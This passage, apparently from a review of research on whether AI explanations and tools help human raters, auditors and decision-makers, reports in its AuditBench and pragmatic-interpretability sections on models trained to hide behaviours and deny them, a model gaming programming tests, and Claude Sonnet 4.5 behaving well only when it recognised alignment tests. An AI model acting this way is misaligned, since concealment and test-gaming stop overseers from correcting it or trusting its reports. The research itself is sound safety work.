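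This time 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used the verdicts, but those without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. People seem to have used the explanations partly as summaries, in place of reading the documents.

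Warren and colleagues conclude that written explanations needn't cause overreliance when people have the evidence available. The experiment only partly supports this. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Participants also lost nothing by choosing to do more research, so they could reject a doubtful verdict more easily than someone with a deadline could.

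In an early trial of the study, the researchers asked people to decide whether each claim was true. People tended to read the documents and ignore the model's verdict and explanation, so the researchers changed the question to make them pay attention to the model. Only three people took part in this trial, but they apparently found the evidence in the documents sufficient to judge a claim.

Evidence can also mislead. The researchers had left out the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign of reliability. The links in the earlier experiment all led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so neither study shows how people would respond to bad sources.

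### Help for people who check AI output

Raters are people who judge AI output so that developers can train and evaluate models. If raters miss an error, developers may train the next model to repeat it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of help let raters catch errors without relying too much on the helper.

In one study, human raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. A separate AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each factual claim and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and the majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Sending those sentences to the raters and leaving the rest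 to the checker raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave different groups of raters different parts of the checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help. Only the search results with the selected quotations improved their accuracy significantly, raising it to 73.3%.

When the checker's verdict was right, the quotations raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 61.5% without the quotations and 64.0% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters two sets of reasoning for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed their accuracy.

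Like the passages in the Quizbowl experiment, the quotations were part of what the model had used and also evidence that a rater could use without knowing the checker's conclusion.

The combined system reached 91.3% with raters who saw the quotations, better than either the checker or the raters alone. But some of that gain may have come from practice. In a later round, more experienced raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences without help, up from 75.1% in the first round, and the combined system reached 90.3% with unaided raters. The quotations no longer helped these raters, and the full output, including the verdict and the checker's confidence, made them less accurate. People may therefore need different help, or none, as they gain experience.

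Two follow-up studies from 2026 tested other kinds of help on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), raters saw GPT-5-mini's top two answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised raters' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain came mainly from raters adopting correct suggestions. Their accuracy didn't improve significantly when the suggestions were wrong.

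Xu and colleagues also had the model split questions into smaller parts and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This helped on small sets of questions about long texts and about facts that people could look up separately. It didn't help people detect deception at all. The researchers suspect that the model's smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether an AI in it was being deceptive, which was what the raters needed to judge.

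In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including tests of whether an AI had lied or planned something unsafe. Unaided raters and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%. They often made different mistakes, and the raters were right on 12.7% of items where Sonnet was wrong.

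In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons for each. The researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence to avoid steering raters towards its first choice. Raters' overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%, but on items Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Even when the right answer was on the list, raters seldom picked it over Sonnet's wrong first choice. On the tests of deception, they did so only 11% of the time.

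Accuracy on Gemini's errors also fell, from 36.2% to 21.8%, when Gemini helped split tasks into parts. Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational, so something other than the help may have caused part of the drop. They also didn't test evidence on its own, so their results don't contradict the benefit Jain and colleagues found. The results do suggest that hiding a model's confidence and offering alternatives isn't enough to stop raters from adopting its mistakes.

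### Reasoning traces and their readers

A model's chain of thought, also called its reasoning trace, can have several readers. The model uses it as working notes, because each new word depends on the words before it. A monitor, either a person or another program, may search it for signs of misconduct, and the user may read it as an explanation.

Developers also use traces from large models to train smaller ones. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked whether the traces that work best for training are also the clearest to people. They trained four small models to answer questions about events that overlap in time, using four kinds of trace. The first was the raw output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The second and third were summaries of that output and after-the-fact explanations based on it, both written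 by another language model. The fourth came from a simple program that picked out the relevant facts.

The raw R1 traces produced the most accurate model in three of four cases. The researchers then showed each kind of trace to a different group of 25 people, who rated it from 1 to 5.

| | Raw R1 traces | Summaries | Later explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
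| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The program's traces were the easiest to follow but improved the models least. So even when explanations are written in ordinary prose, what helps a model can differ from what helps a person. The study covered only one kind of question. People also rated the traces without using them to make a decision, so the clearest trace might not be the one that best helps a user spot a mistake.

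What helps a model can also help the person using it. The tags that Nguyen and colleagues added to questions and answers made the models about two and a half percentage points more accurate on ordinary question-answering tasks. Marking the important facts seems to have stopped the models from overlooking them, and it gave users a quicker way to check the answer.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces only to improve the model and writing separate explanations for users. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models already work roughly this way, producing a summary for people alongside the raw trace. A summary makes sense for a user who finds the trace exhausting, but a monitor still needs the original because the summary might leave out a step that would have revealed a problem. Training a model to write traces that users like could also make the traces easier to read but less informative for the monitor.

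## When is the model's own view of what matters exactly what the user needs?

Someone searching a reasoning trace for signs of misconduct, a developer looking for a fault, and an auditor deciding whether a company should release a model all need to know what influenced the model's output. A faithful explanation therefore helps them directly with their task, as the highlighted snow helped the people judging the husky classifier.

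Decision theory also allows for this exception. The ideal doctor gains nothing from an explanation because a program computes it from a scan and a score she already has. An ideal auditor may have the same scan and score, but she doesn't know how the model got from one to the other. Two models can give a scan the same score, one because of the lungs and the other because of the edge of the film. A faithful map could show her which of the two she has, so it can be useful even to her.

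Explanations should therefore do better with developers and auditors than they did with doctors and fact-checkers. Experiments bear this out only in part.

### Searching for a classifier's mistakes

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a clear success at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The researchers trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which a character was injured. They then paid contractors to write passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe, so that they could train it on its mistakes.

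To speed up the search, they gave contractors a tool that highlighted the words most likely to affect the score, using the size of the gradient. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, ordered by how far each would lower the score. The table gives the average time a contractor needed to find one mistake, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
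|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 13 minutes (12 to 14) |
| After training on earlier mistakes | 44 minutes (31 to 67) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

In eight hours, a contractor with the tool would find about 37 mistakes in the original classifier instead of 24. Contractors also told the researchers that the work was much more frustrating without it.

The experiment can't show which feature saved the time, because contractors always had both or neither. The list of replacements may have saved most of it. A highlight suggests where a change might matter, whereas the list offers a specific change whose effect on the classifier the program has already measured. Bad suggestions also did little harm in this task, because contractors could recognise an injury when they read one and could check the new score after each edit.

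### Learning to predict a model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested saliency maps on their own. Their 1,150 participants studied pictures with a classifier's answers, and most groups also saw a map for each picture. After every five pictures, participants predicted the classifier's answers on seven new ones without maps. Predicting a model's answers is a poor substitute for a task such as identifying an animal, but it is much closer to what a developer does when trying to work out where a model will fail.

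The first of three scenarios repeated the experiment with huskies and wolves, using a classifier that relied on the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, chosen so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. The table shows people's average accuracy over the three tests in each scenario.

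| Shown with the classifier's answers | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| A map unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Gradient map | 66% | 85% | 60% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad significantly improved predictions for the huskies and wolves, and the two gradient methods significantly improved them for the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. The unrelated map had little or no effect in any scenario, so people were learning from what the maps showed. This result is better than the one for hotel reviews, where random highlights had most of the effect of real ones.

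Colin and colleagues measured the maps' faithfulness by deleting the highlighted pixels, and found that it had a weak and possibly negative relationship with how much a method helped people. They suspect that the maps failed on the foxes because a map can show that the ears matter but not which shape of ear goes with which answer, a limitation that Fel's thesis describes. In support of this, the maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. But the evidence comes from only three pairs of classes, and foxes differ from leaves in many other ways.

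In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) recruited people with machine-learning experience and asked them to compare two models, as a developer might. One model detected buses and trains. The researchers had trained the other for the same task but on mislabeled photographs, so it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which model was more likely to be right about each new image.

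Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. Others saw an "oracle" map in place of a real explanation. The researchers drew it by simple rules so that the highlighting pattern usually revealed the correct choice. It was meant to show the most that any saliency map could achieve.

People chose correctly 67.8% of the time without maps and 75.6% of the time with the oracle map, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 56.9% to 68.1% with the oracle map, which again was not significant. Judging from the margins of error, each group had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a useful benefit. Still, anyone who had worked out the oracle's rules could have answered most questions correctly, and people did much worse than that.

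The maps did change what people noticed. Of those who saw the oracle map in the first task, 42% mentioned that one model reacted to cars, compared with 17% of those who saw no map. But in the blurring task, 83% of people without maps noticed that when the model had found no bus or train, blurring the image didn't change its answer, compared with only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. Im and colleagues suggest that people who had a map for every image concentrated on reading each one and missed patterns across images.

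### One model, many questions

A developer usually has a specific question about a model, such as whether it uses a watermark or what would happen if an applicant's income were higher. A faithful explanation may not answer her question.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over some reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

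Suppose a lender scores applications on income alone. An applicant who earns €30,000 gets a score of 0.4, and the average applicant gets 0.6. Income is the only feature, so its SHAP value must account for the whole difference, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would help. The score might rise steadily with income, or it might dip just above €30,000 and climb steeply later, so that the average is still 0.6. Her SHAP value is −0.2 in both cases, but earning slightly more would raise her score in the first and lower it in the second.

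The theorem generalises this. Suppose an auditor uses the scores to decide whether a model reacts to a feature near a particular input. Let sensitivity be her chance of flagging a model that does react, and specificity her chance of clearing one that doesn't, each taken for the model on which she does worst. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If she is sure to flag at least 80% of the models that react, she can't be sure of clearing more than 20% of those that don't. She could do as well by ignoring the scores and flagging 80% of models at random. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input and adjusts their behaviour far from it until both receive the same score.

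The result requires a family of models flexible enough to include such pairs, as neural networks generally are, so it doesn't apply to linear models. The plain gradient still reliably shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. The result also covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show whether the models people train in practice are among the bad cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did close to no better than guessing at showing whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. On simple tables of data, gradients and LIME could do better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but that test scored individual pixels, whereas a person looking at a saliency map judges whole regions.

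They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. The lender can answer the applicant's question without an attribution method by entering a higher income and reading off the new score. Redwood's list of replacements worked the same way, and so did the test in which Clark and colleagues moved the watermarks and measured accuracy again.

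### Faults that nobody has thought of

Direct testing requires a tester who knows what to change. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. They trained models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To make faulty models, they marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Adding the mark to a new image of another class made a faulty model switch to the marked class at least 85% of the time, but affected a sound model less than 10% of the time.

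If a tester already suspects the tag, she can look at maps of tagged images. On the hand X-rays, maps from the faulty model scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to a perfect map of the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from the sound model, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so a tester who saw the tag highlighted could raise a false alarm. Clark and colleagues also found this with watermarks. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

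A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at scans without it, and no map of those scans can highlight the tag.

In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before, and some had been warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

| Shown with the model's answers | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
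|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. A concept score measures how much an output depends on something the user must define in advance, such as stripes. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning.

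That is slightly harsh, because even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores rated the faulty model a point below the sound one, while people who saw only the answers rated the two equally. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and a company would be unlikely to stop a release over neutral ratings. The ratings are also noisy. People who had been warned but saw no explanation rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

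*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defends explanations, arguing that some may be effective at revealing unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare how well every type of explanation does this. Such a score could establish that an explanation contains information about a shortcut, but a tester might still not find it there, as the oracle maps showed.

### An AI agent as the auditor

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave the job to an AI agent. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model at a time and then made ten guesses. An audit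 succeeded if any guess described the hidden behaviour.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation, then gave the agent all the responses, without using the investigated model's internals.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. For the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

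A tool could produce good evidence and still not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of this to the agent neglecting its tools. In two thirds of the audits where one particular tool was available, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted the agent. When it could read summaries of earlier tests, it asked the model only about a third as many questions, and in half of those audits it pursued ideas from the summaries that it would rarely have raised otherwise. A tool meant to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these.

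The agent also struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test results without solving anything. A tool correctly flagged internal activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this plainly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

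Internal evidence sometimes made the difference. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that researchers can label, pointed to AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 of 16 audits. Even here, three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each.

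Ten guesses is generous, because a human auditor who reported ten faults, nine of them imaginary, would waste a lot of a developer's time. Real audits could also be harder, since a behaviour deliberately trained into a model may leave clearer traces than a fault that emerges by accident. But the agent ran on a fairly small model, and a more capable model, or a person, might make better use of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which three out of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

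In a smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues measured how much of the available evidence a reader uses. They trained two models on online comments, but included toxic comments for only one. The auditor saw between one and five of the most important features from a sparse autoencoder and had to identify the model. For an ideal reader, three features contained nearly all the useful information. Because the question was about the model itself, these features by themselves contained most of what the reader needed, unlike the LIME and SHAP explanations in the biopsy example.

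One or two features made no difference to the actual reader's accuracy, three added two percentage points, and five added four. So the reader failed to use most of the information it was given. However, this reader was a language model, Qwen3-14B, which Guo and colleagues used in place of a human auditor. It is unknown how well the model imitates one.

### Useful on a task, or true about the model?

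Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal workings, disagree about how much results like these should matter. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it would judge its methods by how well they performed on chosen tasks. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described this as a shift away from the more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering networks.

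Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a proxy task on current models, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model, and trying the simplest methods first. The team uses a proxy because it wants to make future, much more capable AI safe but can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet.

The main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the alignment tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers at Anthropic found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They needed to know about the model itself, and by looking inside it they learned something they couldn't see from its behaviour. The method was also simple, since they derived the direction from a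 single pair of contrasting prompts. It is hard to rule out that the intervention itself caused some of the misbehaviour.

The Google DeepMind team draws the opposite lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It had measured progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity, but found it hard to tell how much a smaller error mattered. The team learned more by testing them on tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built from their features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false, but the features were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. The team now gives the method lower priority.

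Critics object that a proxy task can diverge from the real goal. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. The team raises the problem itself, with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". This detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such statements but miss a model that deceived people more carefully. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the task and the goal could diverge, and to change the task when they do.

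That is sensible advice, but it doesn't tell researchers how to notice the drift in time. *AuditBench* shows how easily it can happen. The researchers refined their tools with quick tests of whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour, but some tools that did well on these tests failed to help the agent. Success on the easiest models was also a poor predictor of success on the hardest. The researchers noticed both problems because they had a more realistic test to compare against, which nobody has for models that don't exist yet.

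Another objection is that basic understanding has uses nobody can foresee. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the applications of their theories, and requiring results on a chosen task might have stopped them early. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that research on a model's internals is slow and expensive, so it will often lose when it has to compete on a task with methods that ignore the internals, even if it has discovered something true. The essay tells researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

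Google DeepMind replies that a task can itself test understanding. If researchers claim to know why a model refuses harmful requests, they can predict what will happen when they remove the cause, and then check. The team doesn't rule out that more ambitious work will succeed, and wants some people to continue it. But it expects research with regular feedback to progress faster, and thinks there may be only a few years left to make a difference.

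Blackwell's theorem gives the critics some support. Someone who understood a model completely could work out the result of any narrower test of it. For an ideal decision-maker, that understanding would be at least as useful as the test for every decision, including decisions nobody has thought of yet. But the theorem doesn't account for the time and effort needed to gain that understanding. An auditor with a few weeks before a release has to choose between understanding the model partially and running a test designed for the question at hand, and the theorem doesn't rank those two in general.

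## How is an assistive tool specified and tested for one user and one use?

Anyone who wants a test for one question, or a tool for one decision, must first write down that question or decision. Requirements engineers, who work out what software must do before anyone builds it, have tried to do this for explanations since at least 2019. That year, Maximilian Köhl and colleagues proposed that an explainability requirement should name the system, the people who need the explanation, the context, and the aspect of the system to be explained. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) concludes that a system is explainable only to certain groups and in certain respects. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) still starts from a target group and a context.

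Critics complained that the 2019 definition leaves open what a system has to explain, according to *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025). Larissa Chazette and colleagues offered a fuller definition in 2021. It requires an explainer, which may be the system itself, a person or a separate tool, to give the addressee information that enables her to understand the aspect being explained.

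These definitions specify who the help is for, but the only goal they set is understanding. A network could meet them by teaching a doctor how the edge of an X-ray raised the pneumonia score, even if that didn't help her diagnose the patient. For task-specific assistance, the information must instead improve a particular decision.

### The parts of a specification

In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) say that a requirement for an explanation should state who needs it, in which context, in what form, in how much detail, and how to check that the software provides it. The specification for a tool that helps someone make decisions needs a few more entries, such as what the user already knows and how serious each kind of mistake is. The table fills in these entries for an invented case, a moderator who checks posts against a written policy on hate speech.

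| Part | Entry for the moderator |
|---|---|
| User | A trained moderator who knows the policy well but not machine learning |
| Decision | Remove the post or leave it up |
| Information already at hand | The post, the policy and the model's verdict |
| What is missing | Which phrase might break a rule, and what the post is replying to |
| Cost of each error | Equal, until the platform decides otherwise |
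| Time available | 20 seconds per post |
| Form of help | The suspect phrase, the rule it may break, and any sign of an exception, such as a quotation |
| When the model is wrong | She overrules it at least half of the time |
| Measure of success | More correct decisions per 100 posts than the model makes alone |

The entry for the user describes what she knows as well as her job. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort people by knowledge and goals, much as Suresh and colleagues did, but also match explanation methods to each group. They recommend counterfactuals for groups including people who make decisions with a model's help. This matching is less secure, because counterfactuals gave people no measurable help in classifying cases in Haag's pooled experiments. A user's role can therefore narrow the choice of method but can't settle it.

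Finding out what is missing is harder, because people are unreliable judges of what they would use. Obaidi and colleagues describe a "why-not mentality", in which users asked whether they want an explanation tend to say yes because they can't think of a drawback. A moderator would probably say yes to seeing the relevant rule beside each post, but most of the Snapchat moderators who were shown the rule looked at it only when in doubt. A designer would learn more by watching moderators judge a few hundred posts and noting where they hesitate, what else they open and which posts they get wrong.

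The designer may see a need for a change to the system instead of an explanation. Obaidi and colleagues include this option among their types of requirement. If the moderator keeps opening the conversation to see what a post is replying to, the software can show the conversation beside the post.

A requirement also has to be worded precisely enough to test. Obaidi and colleagues wrote a guideline listing ten properties a requirement should have, including a single interpretation and a measurable criterion. They also built a tool that uses a language model to help people follow the guideline. One of the worst-rated requirements written with the tool was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check that they worked.

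Developers often ranked correctness among the most important properties, but the guideline omits it because nobody can tell from a requirement's text whether users have the need it describes. A specification can therefore be clear, complete and testable but address the wrong problem.

### Why the model's errors need their own entry

Suppose the moderator judges 100 posts and the model's verdict is right on 85 of them. The platform is considering two kinds of help. Help A might be a fluent paragraph defending the verdict, while help B might show the marked phrase and any sign of an exception. The figures are illustrative.

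| | Correct when the model is right | Correct when the model is wrong | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 85 |
| Moderator with help A | 95% | 20% | 83.75 |
| Moderator with help B | 90% | 60% | 85.5 |

For every 100 posts, the model makes 15 mistakes. With help A, the moderator corrects 3 of them but overrules 4.25 of the model's right verdicts, so the platform would do better using the model alone. With help B, she corrects 9 mistakes and overrules 8.5 right verdicts, a net gain of half a post over the model alone.

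More generally, let $p$ be the model's accuracy, $a$ the share of its right verdicts that the moderator accepts, and $r$ the share of its wrong verdicts that she corrects. She improves on the model when $(1-p)r > p(1-a)$, or

$$\frac{r}{1-a} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side is 4 for help A and 6 for help B. The right side is about 5.7 when the model is 85% accurate, and 9 when it is 90% accurate. If the moderator's behaviour stayed the same, help B would stop being worthwhile once the model's accuracy passed 85.7%. A small improvement to the model could make her review do more harm than good. The platform would then have to change what it asks her to decide, for example by sending her only the posts on which the model is least confident. Jain and colleagues found that sending people only the least confident cases worked for raters checking facts.

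The harm done by each kind of error can also change the result. Suppose all the model's mistakes are hateful posts that it left up, all the moderator's are harmless posts that she removed, and the platform considers the first kind five times as bad. Help A then prevents 15 units of harm and causes 4.25, so even A is better than the model alone. A team that skipped this entry and counted every error equally would have rejected A.

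### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) suggest asking the user what kind of explanation she needs before designing an algorithm to produce it. Designers usually pick a method first and then look for people who might use it. A chemist might want to know which part of a molecule accounts for its classification, while a forensic expert might want arguments. The designer may have to report that no efficient algorithm can produce the explanation the user wants. Naik and Turán don't expect the approach to work everywhere, but they think it is feasible where users already have a rough idea of what counts as an explanation. Moderation seems to qualify, since the policy implies that a reason consists of a phrase and the rule it breaks.

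Most decision tools recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. Miller (2023) proposes an alternative, evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* The person considers a possible answer, and the tool gives evidence for and against it without necessarily recommending anything.

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. If she chooses basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. This design should keep the doctor from fixing on the machine's first choice. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind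 did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

Two experiments tested evaluative AI and disagreed. In the first, by Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, 302 people judged whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The evidence was a score for each of six features, such as the age of the house. For each possible price, a feature's score is

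$$\log \frac{\text{share of houses at that price with the feature}}{\text{share of all other houses with the feature}}$$

If 30% of expensive houses and 10% of the others were built in the past five years, being new scores log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. A feature equally common in both groups scores zero.

The participants gave a probability for each price. Le and colleagues scored these with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what turned out to be true. A lower score is better.

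| Shown to the participant | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence about it | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the prediction hidden | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about all three prices, with no prediction | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

Evidence about every option gave the best Brier score and reduced overreliance far more than it increased rejection of right answers. But the model was wrong for half of the houses. At these rates, if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction chose the right price instead, people who saw the prediction would make more correct choices than people who saw evidence about all three prices whenever the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The moderator's model is right 85% of the time. The experiment had no group without help, so it can't show whether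 any display improved on people's own judgement.

The second experiment did have such a group. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four workers earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per worker |
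|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Model's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Model's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The group that could request evidence, the closest to Miller's proposal, had the worst average score. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but this group was significantly slower than people with no help. Only 63% of its members opened the evidence on both sides for every worker. When asked how they had decided, people in this group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the workers' characteristics, compared with 3.1 for people without help. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking.

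The studies may disagree partly because they used different kinds of evidence. Kornowicz used SHAP values, counting a positive value as a reason to expect a high income and a negative one as a reason against. The tool therefore presented a description of the model's calculation as if it were evidence about the worker. The scores that Le and colleagues used also came from a model, but they estimate how common a feature is among houses at each price, which is closer to what a buyer needs. Even these scores could mislead people. For one house, the evidence strongly favoured a medium price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the house had sold for a high price.

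Neither experiment tested the kind of decision Miller had in mind, an important, infrequent one made by someone with time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may be best for decisions made at scale, and that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence.

Withholding a tool's recommendation has no proven advantage when the user is under time pressure. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 clinicians had limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They made more correct decisions with a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than with no help, even though some recommendations were wrong. The summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions, but the results with the two kinds of help didn't differ significantly either.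 The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already made an initial decision, so it often served as a check.

A moderator with 20 seconds per post has little time to explore hypotheses. The specification for her tool therefore keeps the model's verdict and takes only one idea from evaluative AI, showing the best evidence against the verdict as well as the evidence for it. If the model calls a post hateful because it contains a slur, the display would also mark the words "he shouted at me", which suggest that the writer is quoting an attacker. No study has tested this design, so the platform would need to check whether it works.

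### When an attribution is the right form

Suppose an engineer at the same platform needs to know whether the model reacts to the mere mention of an ethnic group. Her question is about the model, so a feature attribution may suit her, but she still has to choose from dozens of methods. People often choose one because it is popular or a colleague has used it, according to MIT EECS's *New tool helps people choose the right method for evaluating AI models*. To help with this choice, researchers from MIT and IBM developed saliency cards, which summarise each method under ten headings.

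One heading on the card covers how much a method depends on settings the user must choose. For example, the reference image for Integrated Gradients is usually black. The method multiplies an average gradient by the difference between each pixel and the reference, so a black pixel always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. Black areas can be meaningful on an X-ray, so the card warns the user about this limitation before she relies on the map.

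The researchers interviewed eight experts, including a radiologist who was new to machine learning. He preferred some noise in the maps because it helped him deal with uncertainty, though developers often assume that clinicians want sharp ones. No two of the eight had the same priorities, even when they had the same job. This supports writing a specification for a particular user rather than a profession, though eight people are too few to show how much priorities vary. All eight found the cards helpful for comparing methods, but the interviews didn't test whether people who use the cards choose better methods. Using the cards also presupposes that the user needs an attribution, which she should have established first.

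### Measuring people before building anything

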